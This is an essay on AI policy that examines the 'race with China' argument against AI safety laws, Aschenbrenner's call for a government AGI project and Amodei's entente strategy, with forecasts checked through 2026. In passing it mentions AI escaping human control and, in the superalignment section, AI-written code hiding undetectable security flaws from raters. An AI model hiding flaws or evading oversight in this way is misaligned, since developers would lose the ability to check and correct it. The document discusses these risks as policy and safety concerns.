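# AI safety advocates, the race with China and the industry case against regulation

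## The China argument against AI rules, and how to tell whether it was borrowed

Americans disagree about how far governments should regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and about how to deal with China, whose government published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in the field by 2030. Executives, investors and elected officials have linked the two disputes by arguing that if the United States burdens its own developers with rules, China will overtake it. They have made this argument in debates over antitrust and privacy and, since 2023, over laws meant to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe.

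Safety advocates, who want binding rules on AI, worry that advanced AI could help someone kill on a mass scale or could escape human control. They include academics, campaigners and some founders of AI companies. Their opponents are companies and officials who want few binding rules. The groups overlap. Anthropic, which researchers founded after leaving OpenAI in alarm at its pace, both warns about the technology and sells it. In 2024 some well-known people in AI safety also argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all mental tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies hold the lead. By 2025 OpenAI was citing competition with China in its case against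 state safety laws. The arguments are clearly similar, but it is harder to establish whether the companies borrowed theirs, because the industry had been talking about China for years.

Authors define AGI in different ways, so a person who expects AI to replace every kind of expert will see higher stakes in a race than a person who expects better software. "Frontier AI" is a more practical term that covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.

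Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The Biden administration imposed sweeping ones, aimed mainly at China, in October 2022. According to an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), they cover chips, the machines that make them, the work of Americans who service advanced chip factories in China, and some foreign products that contain American technology. Preemption means federal law overriding state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the moratorium's supporters warned of losing the AI arms race to China without it. Export controls hold China back, while preemption frees American developers from state rules. A person can favour either, both or neither, so a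 wish to "beat China" does little by itself to determine which they support.

### The steps of the argument

Written out, the race argument against regulation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will decide which countries hold power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Rules on AI slow American companies.
4. Therefore rules on AI help China.

A safety advocate can easily accept the claims about power and about China's position. Someone who expects AGI has more reason than most to think that AI will decide national power. Scott Alexander, a blogger on the safety side, accepts in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the more important AI is, the more it matters that free countries get it first. People who agree on this still disagree about policy. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that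 Amodei described chip sales to China as "mortgaging our future as a country", while at the same summit Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put beating China ahead of regulating AI.

Both claims can be disputed, though. In another essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that nobody "won" electricity in a way that mattered to the balance of power. Edison got rich, and every developed country has electricity today. If AI turns out to be like electricity in this respect, the premise about national power is false and the argument that depends on it fails.

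People often confuse how good China's AI models are with what its government is trying to do. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Alexander put total American computing power in 2025 at about ten times China's and translated that into a lead of one to two years. On China's aims, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry as a whole care more about several different races, including one for model efficiency, than about a single race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

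Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, objects that the Chinese Communist Party has redirected capital very fast before, so its present lack of interest in AGI could change. That seems right, and it means that doubts about Beijing's intentions weaken the race argument less than its critics sometimes suppose, since the argument only requires that China could overtake.

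The China argument against safety laws depends on the claim that they slow American companies, and some laws would slow them more than others. Alexander estimated the burden of two state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Broadly, they require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with bioweapons or attacks on infrastructure, and tell the government if they could. He started with the budgets of two nonprofits that already run such tests, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year, and rounded the total up to $25 million to allow for company salaries. That is about 0.1% of the cost of a training run, which he expected to be at least $25 billion. People who work at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He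 allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. On those figures, a tenfold advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander's numbers are rough, he wants safety laws, and delay is hard to convert into dollars. But even if he is off by a factor of ten, the effect of those laws is small next to that of chip sales. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stops and 10 times as much if it continues. If Washington also allowed direct sales of advanced chips, the ratio would drop to about two. Alexander concedes that the China argument applies to other kinds of rules. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as he describes it, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess their systems for discrimination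 every year. He thinks such requirements could slow the everyday adoption of AI, which is where China hopes to win.

Even if rules help China, it doesn't follow that there should be none. The time saved would also have to be worth more than the harm the rules would have prevented. Abiri calls the belief that it always is the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a lead gained through deregulation won't last, while the missing safeguards leave Americans exposed to cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A narrow gap, which people usually treat as a reason to hurry, then becomes a reason not to, because a few extra weeks gain little if rivals catch up in months whatever happens. Someone who expects AGI soon can answer that a few weeks at the right moment could decide everything. So the strongest version of the case for haste relies on a belief about AGI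 that safety advocates did a great deal to spread.

### The argument before 2024

The weaker version didn't depend on that belief, and it is older. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on some 87 million users. A news photographer took a picture of his notes on the table. The reply under the prompt "Break Up FB?" was "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018).

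Zuckerberg brought up China when Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. He replied that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas such as face recognition, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (CNN, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress*, 2018). He did not use that argument when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him on whether Facebook was a monopoly, and answered that it didn't feel like one to him (CNN, *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal*, 2018).

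Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the race argument, presents this testimony as a move to head off oversight, which slightly overstates the case. In the same answer, Zuckerberg accepted special consent for face recognition, and he told Graham that the real question was which regulation was right, not whether to have any. Still, a large technology company used the China argument six years before Aschenbrenner's essay.

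The claims about power and about China gained official backing in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members, published its final report. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Robert Work as vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they described China as an AI peer in many areas and wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with it. They wanted the government to do more, and asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, a new technology council in the White House and an academy to train public servants in digital skills. They also wanted democracies to build privacy-protecting standards into AI. They did not complain in the letter that rules slow American firms. If anything, the report pointed toward more regulation.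 The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that the report's material on privacy and civil liberties could have significant implications for oversight of private business.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the full race argument against regulation while rejecting nearly everything safety advocates believed about AI. He did so in an essay published on the firm's website on June 6, 2023, which Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, called a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people as "a profound category error" and compared the AI-risk movement to an apocalypse cult. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse AI, but thought that existing laws and defensive uses of AI could handle it. "The single greatest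 risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", he wrote, and his remedy was to drive AI into the economy as fast as possible instead of giving way to panic.

Andreessen also described how well the China argument worked. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that on a podcast that July he recounted having two conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington. In one, he said, the government hated technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once he mentioned China, the same official wanted American technology companies to succeed.

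Others in the industry made similar arguments to Congress. Abiri reports that a technology trade group warned at a 2023 Senate hearing that too much regulation would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a theme of "AI nationalism" in the testimony, the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, instead cautioned senators against adopting regulations that China already had.

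Safety-aligned people were also making the China argument before 2024. In July 2023, seven weeks after Andreessen's essay, Amodei told the Senate that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years. According to Abiri, he also argued that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with different values.

### What would count as borrowing

These arguments were already circulating widely, so a company that sounded like Aschenbrenner or Amodei in 2025 could have taken its lines from Schmidt's commission, Andreessen or its own lobbyists. It could also have arrived at them alone, because anyone who wants something from Washington has a motive to mention China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Similar wording alone is weak evidence of borrowing. In 2024 a website opposing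 SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner published his essay the same year, but Andreessen Horowitz funded the website, and the firm's co-founder had been making that case since 2023.

Better evidence comes in four kinds. The simplest is a citation of the safety author's text in a company filing, government report or speech. A citation shows that someone knew of the text and found it useful to mention, but not that the text changed anyone's mind, since officials also cite whatever supports a decision they have already made.

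Access to the people who made a decision can be evidence of influence that no document cites. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces key work on the 2022 export controls to a small circle that included Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both went on to the White House. Members of this circle had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk. (The same foundation, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder, as the outlet discloses.) This is decent evidence that people with safety concerns shaped policy towards China. It doesn't show who shaped the case against regulation, because access to one decision isn't evidence of influence over another.

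Timing is better at ruling out borrowing than at proving it. A premise that appears in industry texts only after a safety author has published it may have been borrowed. If it appeared there earlier, the author can't be its source, though a respected name may have lent it credibility. The premise must also be specific. The claim that America must beat China in AI was already common by 2021. The claim that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance was more distinctive, and Transformer dates its popularity in policy circles to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But even distinctive ideas can be older than they look. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and that his company would need billions of public dollars to match it.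 One official came to regard the warning as a sales pitch.

Finally, a borrower may keep the conclusion and drop the safety condition. Safety authors who want democracies to stay ahead usually add the condition that the lead provide time for safety work or that developers accept rules along the way. A company or official who repeats the call to stay ahead without that condition is using the argument for a purpose its author may not share. The omission suggests borrowing, but someone who never read the safety author would also leave the condition out, and Andreessen's 2023 essay had none. The omission is better evidence when a citation, a personal connection or the order of events already suggests that the speaker knew the original.

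## Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for a government AGI project, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen at the top of his class. He later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). The team's two leaders left the following month, and OpenAI disbanded the team (Lee, 2024, *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*).

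On June 4 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of about 50,000 words, on a website of the same name. He predicted that the US government would take over building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, and argued that nobody else could do it safely. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he rejected both the "doomers", who wanted to pause AI, and the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who wanted to build it as fast as possible and denied the risks. He called his own view "AGI realism".

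He also stood to gain financially from the enormous spending on chips and power that he was urging, though that doesn't make him wrong. He mentions in the same chapter that he had bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, and he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised the essay on June 23.

### From trend lines to a national project

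The forecast comes first, because everything else depends on it. In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that each factor was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, which means about tripling. Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and the models went, in his comparison, from a preschooler's ability to a smart high-schooler's. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, or a factor of 100,000. (The two trends alone give four. The fifth needs something extra, such as the $100 billion computing cluster that he thought plausible.)

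He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which meant giving models tools, memory and time to think so that they work more like remote colleagues than chatbots. Together, the three would produce AGI, which he defined as AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but admitted that the error bars were large, in part because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

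In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research next, with a leading company running the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. They would still have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, so he assumes that a million times more effort yields only about ten times faster progress, enough to achieve a decade of algorithmic improvement in a year. He reports a good objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that the tens of thousands of academics already doing this kind of research add little to progress at the leading labs. Lee did not expect an intelligence explosion this decade, "or maybe ever". In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) thought that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

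A few months' lead matters because of the intelligence explosion. A country six months behind would have slightly worse software if AI improved steadily, but it would face something it could not match if AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman within a year. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The comparison is weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner recognises this and argues that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them, with swarms of tiny drones or much better missile defence. His argument depends on this claim, because China would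 not be at America's mercy if it could still retaliate, but the claim is among the most speculative in the essay.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models equal at best to those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could compete by building more electricity capacity than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that the labs guarded their secrets about as well as any startup. Google DeepMind, possibly the most careful of them, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale that runs to 4. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that lab employees were working on their laptops at Starbucks. Aschenbrenner also quotes Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposed AI rules, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research.

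In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, for which the labs will "voluntarily" merge, Congress will spend trillions, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He insists that his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He argues that no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service and that no chief executive should command a weapon of this kind. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 scorecard on a personal website, describes this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, which overstates his position a little. He had in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and said that the project might involve literal nationalisation but need not.

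### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wanted America ahead partly because he feared Chinese rule and partly because he thought AI could go wrong whoever built it. The second reason distinguishes him from an ordinary China hawk, and it depends on a technical problem he had worked on at OpenAI.

In 2024 developers steered their models largely by having people rate the output and training the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The chapter *Superalignment* gives an example where this wouldn't work. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, nobody could tell whether the code contained a hidden security flaw, so nobody could rate it. Aschenbrenner proposes using improved versions of existing methods on systems that are only somewhat smarter than people. Those systems would then do the alignment research (research into making AI reliably do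 what its developers intend) for the next generation, and so on.

Each step requires great confidence in the one before, and in an intelligence explosion the steps arrive within months of each other. At some point the evidence will be ambiguous, and the developers will need to pause or shift much of their computing power from making the AI more capable to making it safe. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay.

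Whether developers can safely pause for six months depends on the size of their lead. Aschenbrenner calls giving up part of a lead for safety "cashing in". If China keeps working during the pause, a developer that began two years ahead will still be eighteen months ahead when it resumes, but one that began two months ahead will be four months behind. If Aschenbrenner is right about military power, the second developer may have lost everything by then, and because it knows this, it won't pause.

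A lead over China therefore improves safety only if the government uses some of it for safety work. Each month used this way shortens the lead by a month, so the government cannot do this and still finish with the largest possible lead.

The lead also has to be over every competitor. A company that is two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor is under nearly the same pressure as before. This is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted the labs in a single project, since they would have to coordinate in order to slow down. Freeing each lab from regulation would not change the competition between them.

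### Which conditions anyone could enforce

Aschenbrenner attached three conditions to American leadership: the labs must be secure, the project must do the alignment work, and the United States must later offer its rivals a deal.

Security is the most enforceable of them. A government can vet employees, guard buildings, require that data centres have no connection to the internet, and prosecute people who leak. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of China stealing a finished AGI below ten percent. Even that might not be enough. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the necessary security as greater than anyone has ever achieved.

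Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow the labs, and uses 10% as an example. He argues that no lab will accept this alone, since its competitors would pull ahead, but that the country is better off if all of them do, because progress at 90% speed that America keeps is worth more than progress at full speed that China steals. He is in effect using the race with China to argue for a binding rule that slows every American developer, whereas companies usually cite the race to argue against regulation.

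The condition on alignment is only partly enforceable. An official could check what share of the computers was being used for safety work, or order a delay to a training run. But Aschenbrenner also wants "extremely high confidence" before each big step, and he says the science of measuring alignment is in its infancy. He sets no threshold at which the project must halt, and he gives nobody outside it the power to halt it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds fixed in advance, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and protection for whistleblowers. These rules are sensible, but a project that sets them for itself can presumably waive them when an intelligence report indicates that China has nearly caught up.

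The offer to rivals is the least enforceable part of Aschenbrenner's plan. He proposes that, once it is clear America will win, it promise China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous uses and on China's own superintelligence work. America could enforce this deal on China by force, but nobody could hold America to it. He dismisses an early treaty as "fanciful" because a decisive advantage would tempt either side to cheat, yet in his scenario America later holds that advantage. He answers that a beaten China would have no alternative, and that Washington would want to avoid a last-ditch attack. He may be right, but Chinese leaders who can see this coming have a reason to act before they are beaten.

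### Would it work?

Some of Aschenbrenner's own evidence weakens his case. He writes that no lab had shown much willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that he was "not confident" a government would be competent at it either. His favourite precedent, the Manhattan Project, is also discouraging, because it kept going after its rival had dropped out of the race. The United States built the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested a bomb the following July. The comparison is imperfect, since the war with Japan was still going on and nobody worried that the bomb would disobey its makers, as people do about AGI.

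Uncertainty about the size of the lead makes this worse. Scott Alexander's figures on computing power implied a US lead of one to two years, while the performance comparison that Abiri cites suggested a much narrower gap. A project leader who can't tell which is right and thinks losing would be fatal will plan for the narrower gap and won't slow down. So under Aschenbrenner's assumptions, a lead may be necessary for caution, but it is far from sufficient. Safety researchers have also formally modelled this relationship between lead and caution.

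The project could also provoke China. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives to strike first "will be tremendous", because whoever is behind will want to disable the leader's data centres before it is too late. He also believed in 2024 that Beijing had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, and a project on which Congress spent trillions would probably change that. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that a story in which only national victory brings safety helps to create the race it is supposed to describe.

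Aschenbrenner reasonably answers that China will notice anyway once AI companies are worth trillions of dollars and software engineers are being replaced. If that's right, the project affects only the timing of a serious Chinese effort. But the project is supposed to gain time, so if it brings that effort forward by a year, it has to gain America a year just to offset the loss.

### The forecasts by December 2026

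Aschenbrenner's predictions have been most accurate about industry and least accurate about politics, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reaches the same conclusion. He predicted in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that many trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centres and electricity before 2030, and the build-out since he wrote it has been vast.

His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, was a bet on that prediction. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that he launched it in July 2024 with no experience of managing money and that it gained more than 1,000%. It reached $45 billion in assets in July 2026. The fund had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%, and when semiconductor stocks fell, it had to sell its leveraged stock positions to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, which left about $10 billion. It also tried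 to sell an investment in Anthropic, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026). *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 6 he had returned to investing with a $400 million bet. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was exploring a return to leveraged trading. The collapse is poor evidence about AGI in either direction, because a fund with that much leverage can fail in a bad month even if its long-term view is correct.

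Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast has a year left to run, and it looks much less eccentric than it did in 2024. AI models now work as agents, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write most of the code at the leading labs. They do not yet do the whole job of an AI researcher, which is the standard he set for AGI.

He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. This prediction is hard to check because successful spying stays secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national effort, states that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. That is a judgement about likelihood and does not show that any particular breakthrough was stolen.

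The government project Aschenbrenner called for does not exist. The labs haven't merged, and they compete as fiercely as ever. His forecast runs until 2028, so he hasn't been proved wrong. But so far the country has got the chips and power stations without the state control he thought would have to accompany them.

### Who took it up

The essay spread quickly among people who build and invest in AI. Axios called it a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations" but warned that much of it was speculation. Son describes it as required reading in Silicon Valley. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had for years discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

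Ivanka Trump also shared the essay on X, according to *Antidote to situational awareness*, an anonymous critique. *America's Superintelligence Project* links to a post of hers from September 25, 2024, six weeks before her father won the presidential election. The critique claims that the essay "deeply influenced" the national security establishment and the administration, and cites her post as support. Her post is good evidence that the essay was circulating among people close to power, but she held no office at the time, so it is very weak evidence that the essay changed policy. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI, and people disagree about whether Aschenbrenner was the cause.

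None of these people was using the essay to oppose a safety law. *America's Superintelligence Project* used it to argue for deeper government involvement. It is unclear whether any company or official has cited the essay against a particular AI rule, but it contains passages that could be used that way. Aschenbrenner complains that American power projects get stuck in "environmental review, permitting, and regulation" for a decade. He worries that China could move faster because it would take fewer sensible precautions and have less "unreasonable regulation and delay". He calls proposals such as licences and safety standards a category error, and nearly all other arguments over AI governance "a sideshow". A reader could easily conclude that state safety laws were a waste of time.

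He considers those laws too weak, however. He allows that regulation might suit slow AI development, but thinks an intelligence explosion will require something closer to running a war. SB 53 requires a developer to produce a safety policy and some reports. Under Aschenbrenner's project, the government would decide whom the developer could hire and where those employees worked, watch them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave, and reserve for itself the military uses of what they built. He also suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

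## Dario Amodei's proposal that democracies keep the lead, 2024 to mid-2026

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for staying ahead of China in AI. Four months earlier, in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner had called for the government to take charge of building superintelligence, which would have taken control of it away from companies like Anthropic. Amodei's plan kept those companies in business. He and Anthropic revised it several times over the next twenty months. At first, the purpose of the lead was to defeat dictatorships. By 2026 it was also meant to provide time to make AI safe, and Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

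### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is optimistic about AI's potential to cure diseases and end poverty. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and runs in millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to improve human health by default, but sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy, since better surveillance and propaganda are useful to autocrats. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

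Amodei proposes that democracies keep the lead through an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain for AI and scale up quickly, which in practice means training larger models on more chips, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use its advantage, which Amodei says need only be temporary, to achieve "robust military superiority". It would also offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that agree to support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until even the worst of them would be better off giving up the contest and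 taking the same deal. At best, he writes, the result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top.

Aschenbrenner also planned to make China an offer once it could no longer win, but he would have promised noninterference. Amodei, by contrast, hopes that democracies will provide AI services that autocrats can't block, and that these will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the entente ends with the Communist Party out of power, and would then have strong reason to resist it early. The physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

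Amodei said he wanted democracies to lead so that authoritarian states could not overpower them or abuse human rights at home. He did not propose using the lead to make AI safer, and if anything, his phrase "scaling quickly" suggests the opposite.

### The case for chip controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as one of OpenAI's best at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Many people concluded that export controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered more.

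His argument rests on the claim that when training gets cheaper, developers spend as much as before, or more, and get a smarter model. Spending more on training makes a model predictably better. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks and a $10 million model solves 40%. Better methods also keep lowering the price of any given level of ability, he guesses by about fourfold a year. So when DeepSeek found a cheaper way to train, American companies could use the same methods, and whoever had the most chips would still come out ahead.

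Amodei also argued that DeepSeek had achieved less than the headlines suggested. He said its model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that its cost savings were at best in line with the usual trend. According to reports he thought plausible but could not confirm, DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

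Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would put more of its talent into military uses and pull ahead. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, with only the United States and its allies having such systems. Smuggling at this scale didn't worry him much, because he thought a country could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also thought a temporary lead might become durable, since AI can help build better AI.

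Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the opposing case that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce chips efficiently, while costing American firms sales. Amodei answered that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American competitors, so scarcity could not have been the main cause of its innovations. Anthropic later added that researchers discover efficient methods by running experiments, which require chips, and that Beijing had been investing heavily in its chip industry for years before the controls began.

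These are good replies to the claim that controls backfire, and the controls do seem to have limited China's supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It is less clear that a shortage of chips has held back China's best models nearly as much.

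Amodei added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and economic benefits of AI. Separating the two is difficult because the same chips can be used to design drugs and drones. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, raised this problem with him in an interview. The obvious solution is to share the drugs but not the chips, which would leave China dependent on the coalition's goodwill.

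Governments and companies met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. In its statement on the summit, Anthropic called for democracies to stay ahead in AI and control its supply chain. It also wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans, which until then had been voluntary, and to help outside evaluators measure the risks.

### Buying time for safety

By January 2026 Amodei had come to see the lead as a way to make time for safety. *The Adolescence of Technology* admits a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead of authoritarian states. Amodei dismisses stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. (In September 2026 he nevertheless proposed a way of slowing development.) But he thinks a "slight moderation" is possible, because democracies could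 deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the resulting buffer to build powerful AI more carefully.

This differs from Aschenbrenner's idea of "cashing in" a lead, which uses up a month of lead for every month of safety work. If controls slow China down, American developers can do some safety work without shrinking their lead. For example, if Chinese developers need eighteen months for work that takes Americans twelve, the Americans can spend six months in every eighteen on safety and stay just as far ahead. How much time they gain depends on whether the controls slow China's progress, and by how much.

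Aschenbrenner would have merged the American companies so that they could slow down together. Amodei would keep them separate and put them under a "common legal framework" of industry standards and regulation. His plan depends on this regulation because without it, domestic competition would discourage any company from using the lead over China for safety. People who cite Amodei on China to argue against such rules leave out this part of his plan.

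He also wanted limits on the democracies themselves. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat and democratic governments second, and he also listed AI companies. He worried that the usual checks on a government that turned on its own citizens would fail, because few people would need to cooperate to run an army of drones or read a whole country's messages. He wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely.

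### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028 if they acted at once. The company thought American models were then at least several months ahead, and blamed two loopholes for the narrow gap.

One loophole was access to American chips. Prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered selling the chips but not renting time on them. The other loophole was what Anthropic calls "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company, collects answers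 from the company's model and trains its own model to imitate them.

Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, the United States has closed the loopholes, and China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are cheap, only a few months behind, and running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres across much of the developing world, while China's military hackers have gained access to more critical infrastructure.

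Anthropic thinks the countries compete on four "fronts", and the months of lead measure only one of them, which country has the most capable models. The others are how well each country puts AI to use at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and which country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers capability the most important but accepts that China could gain the advantage with less capable models by adopting AI faster.

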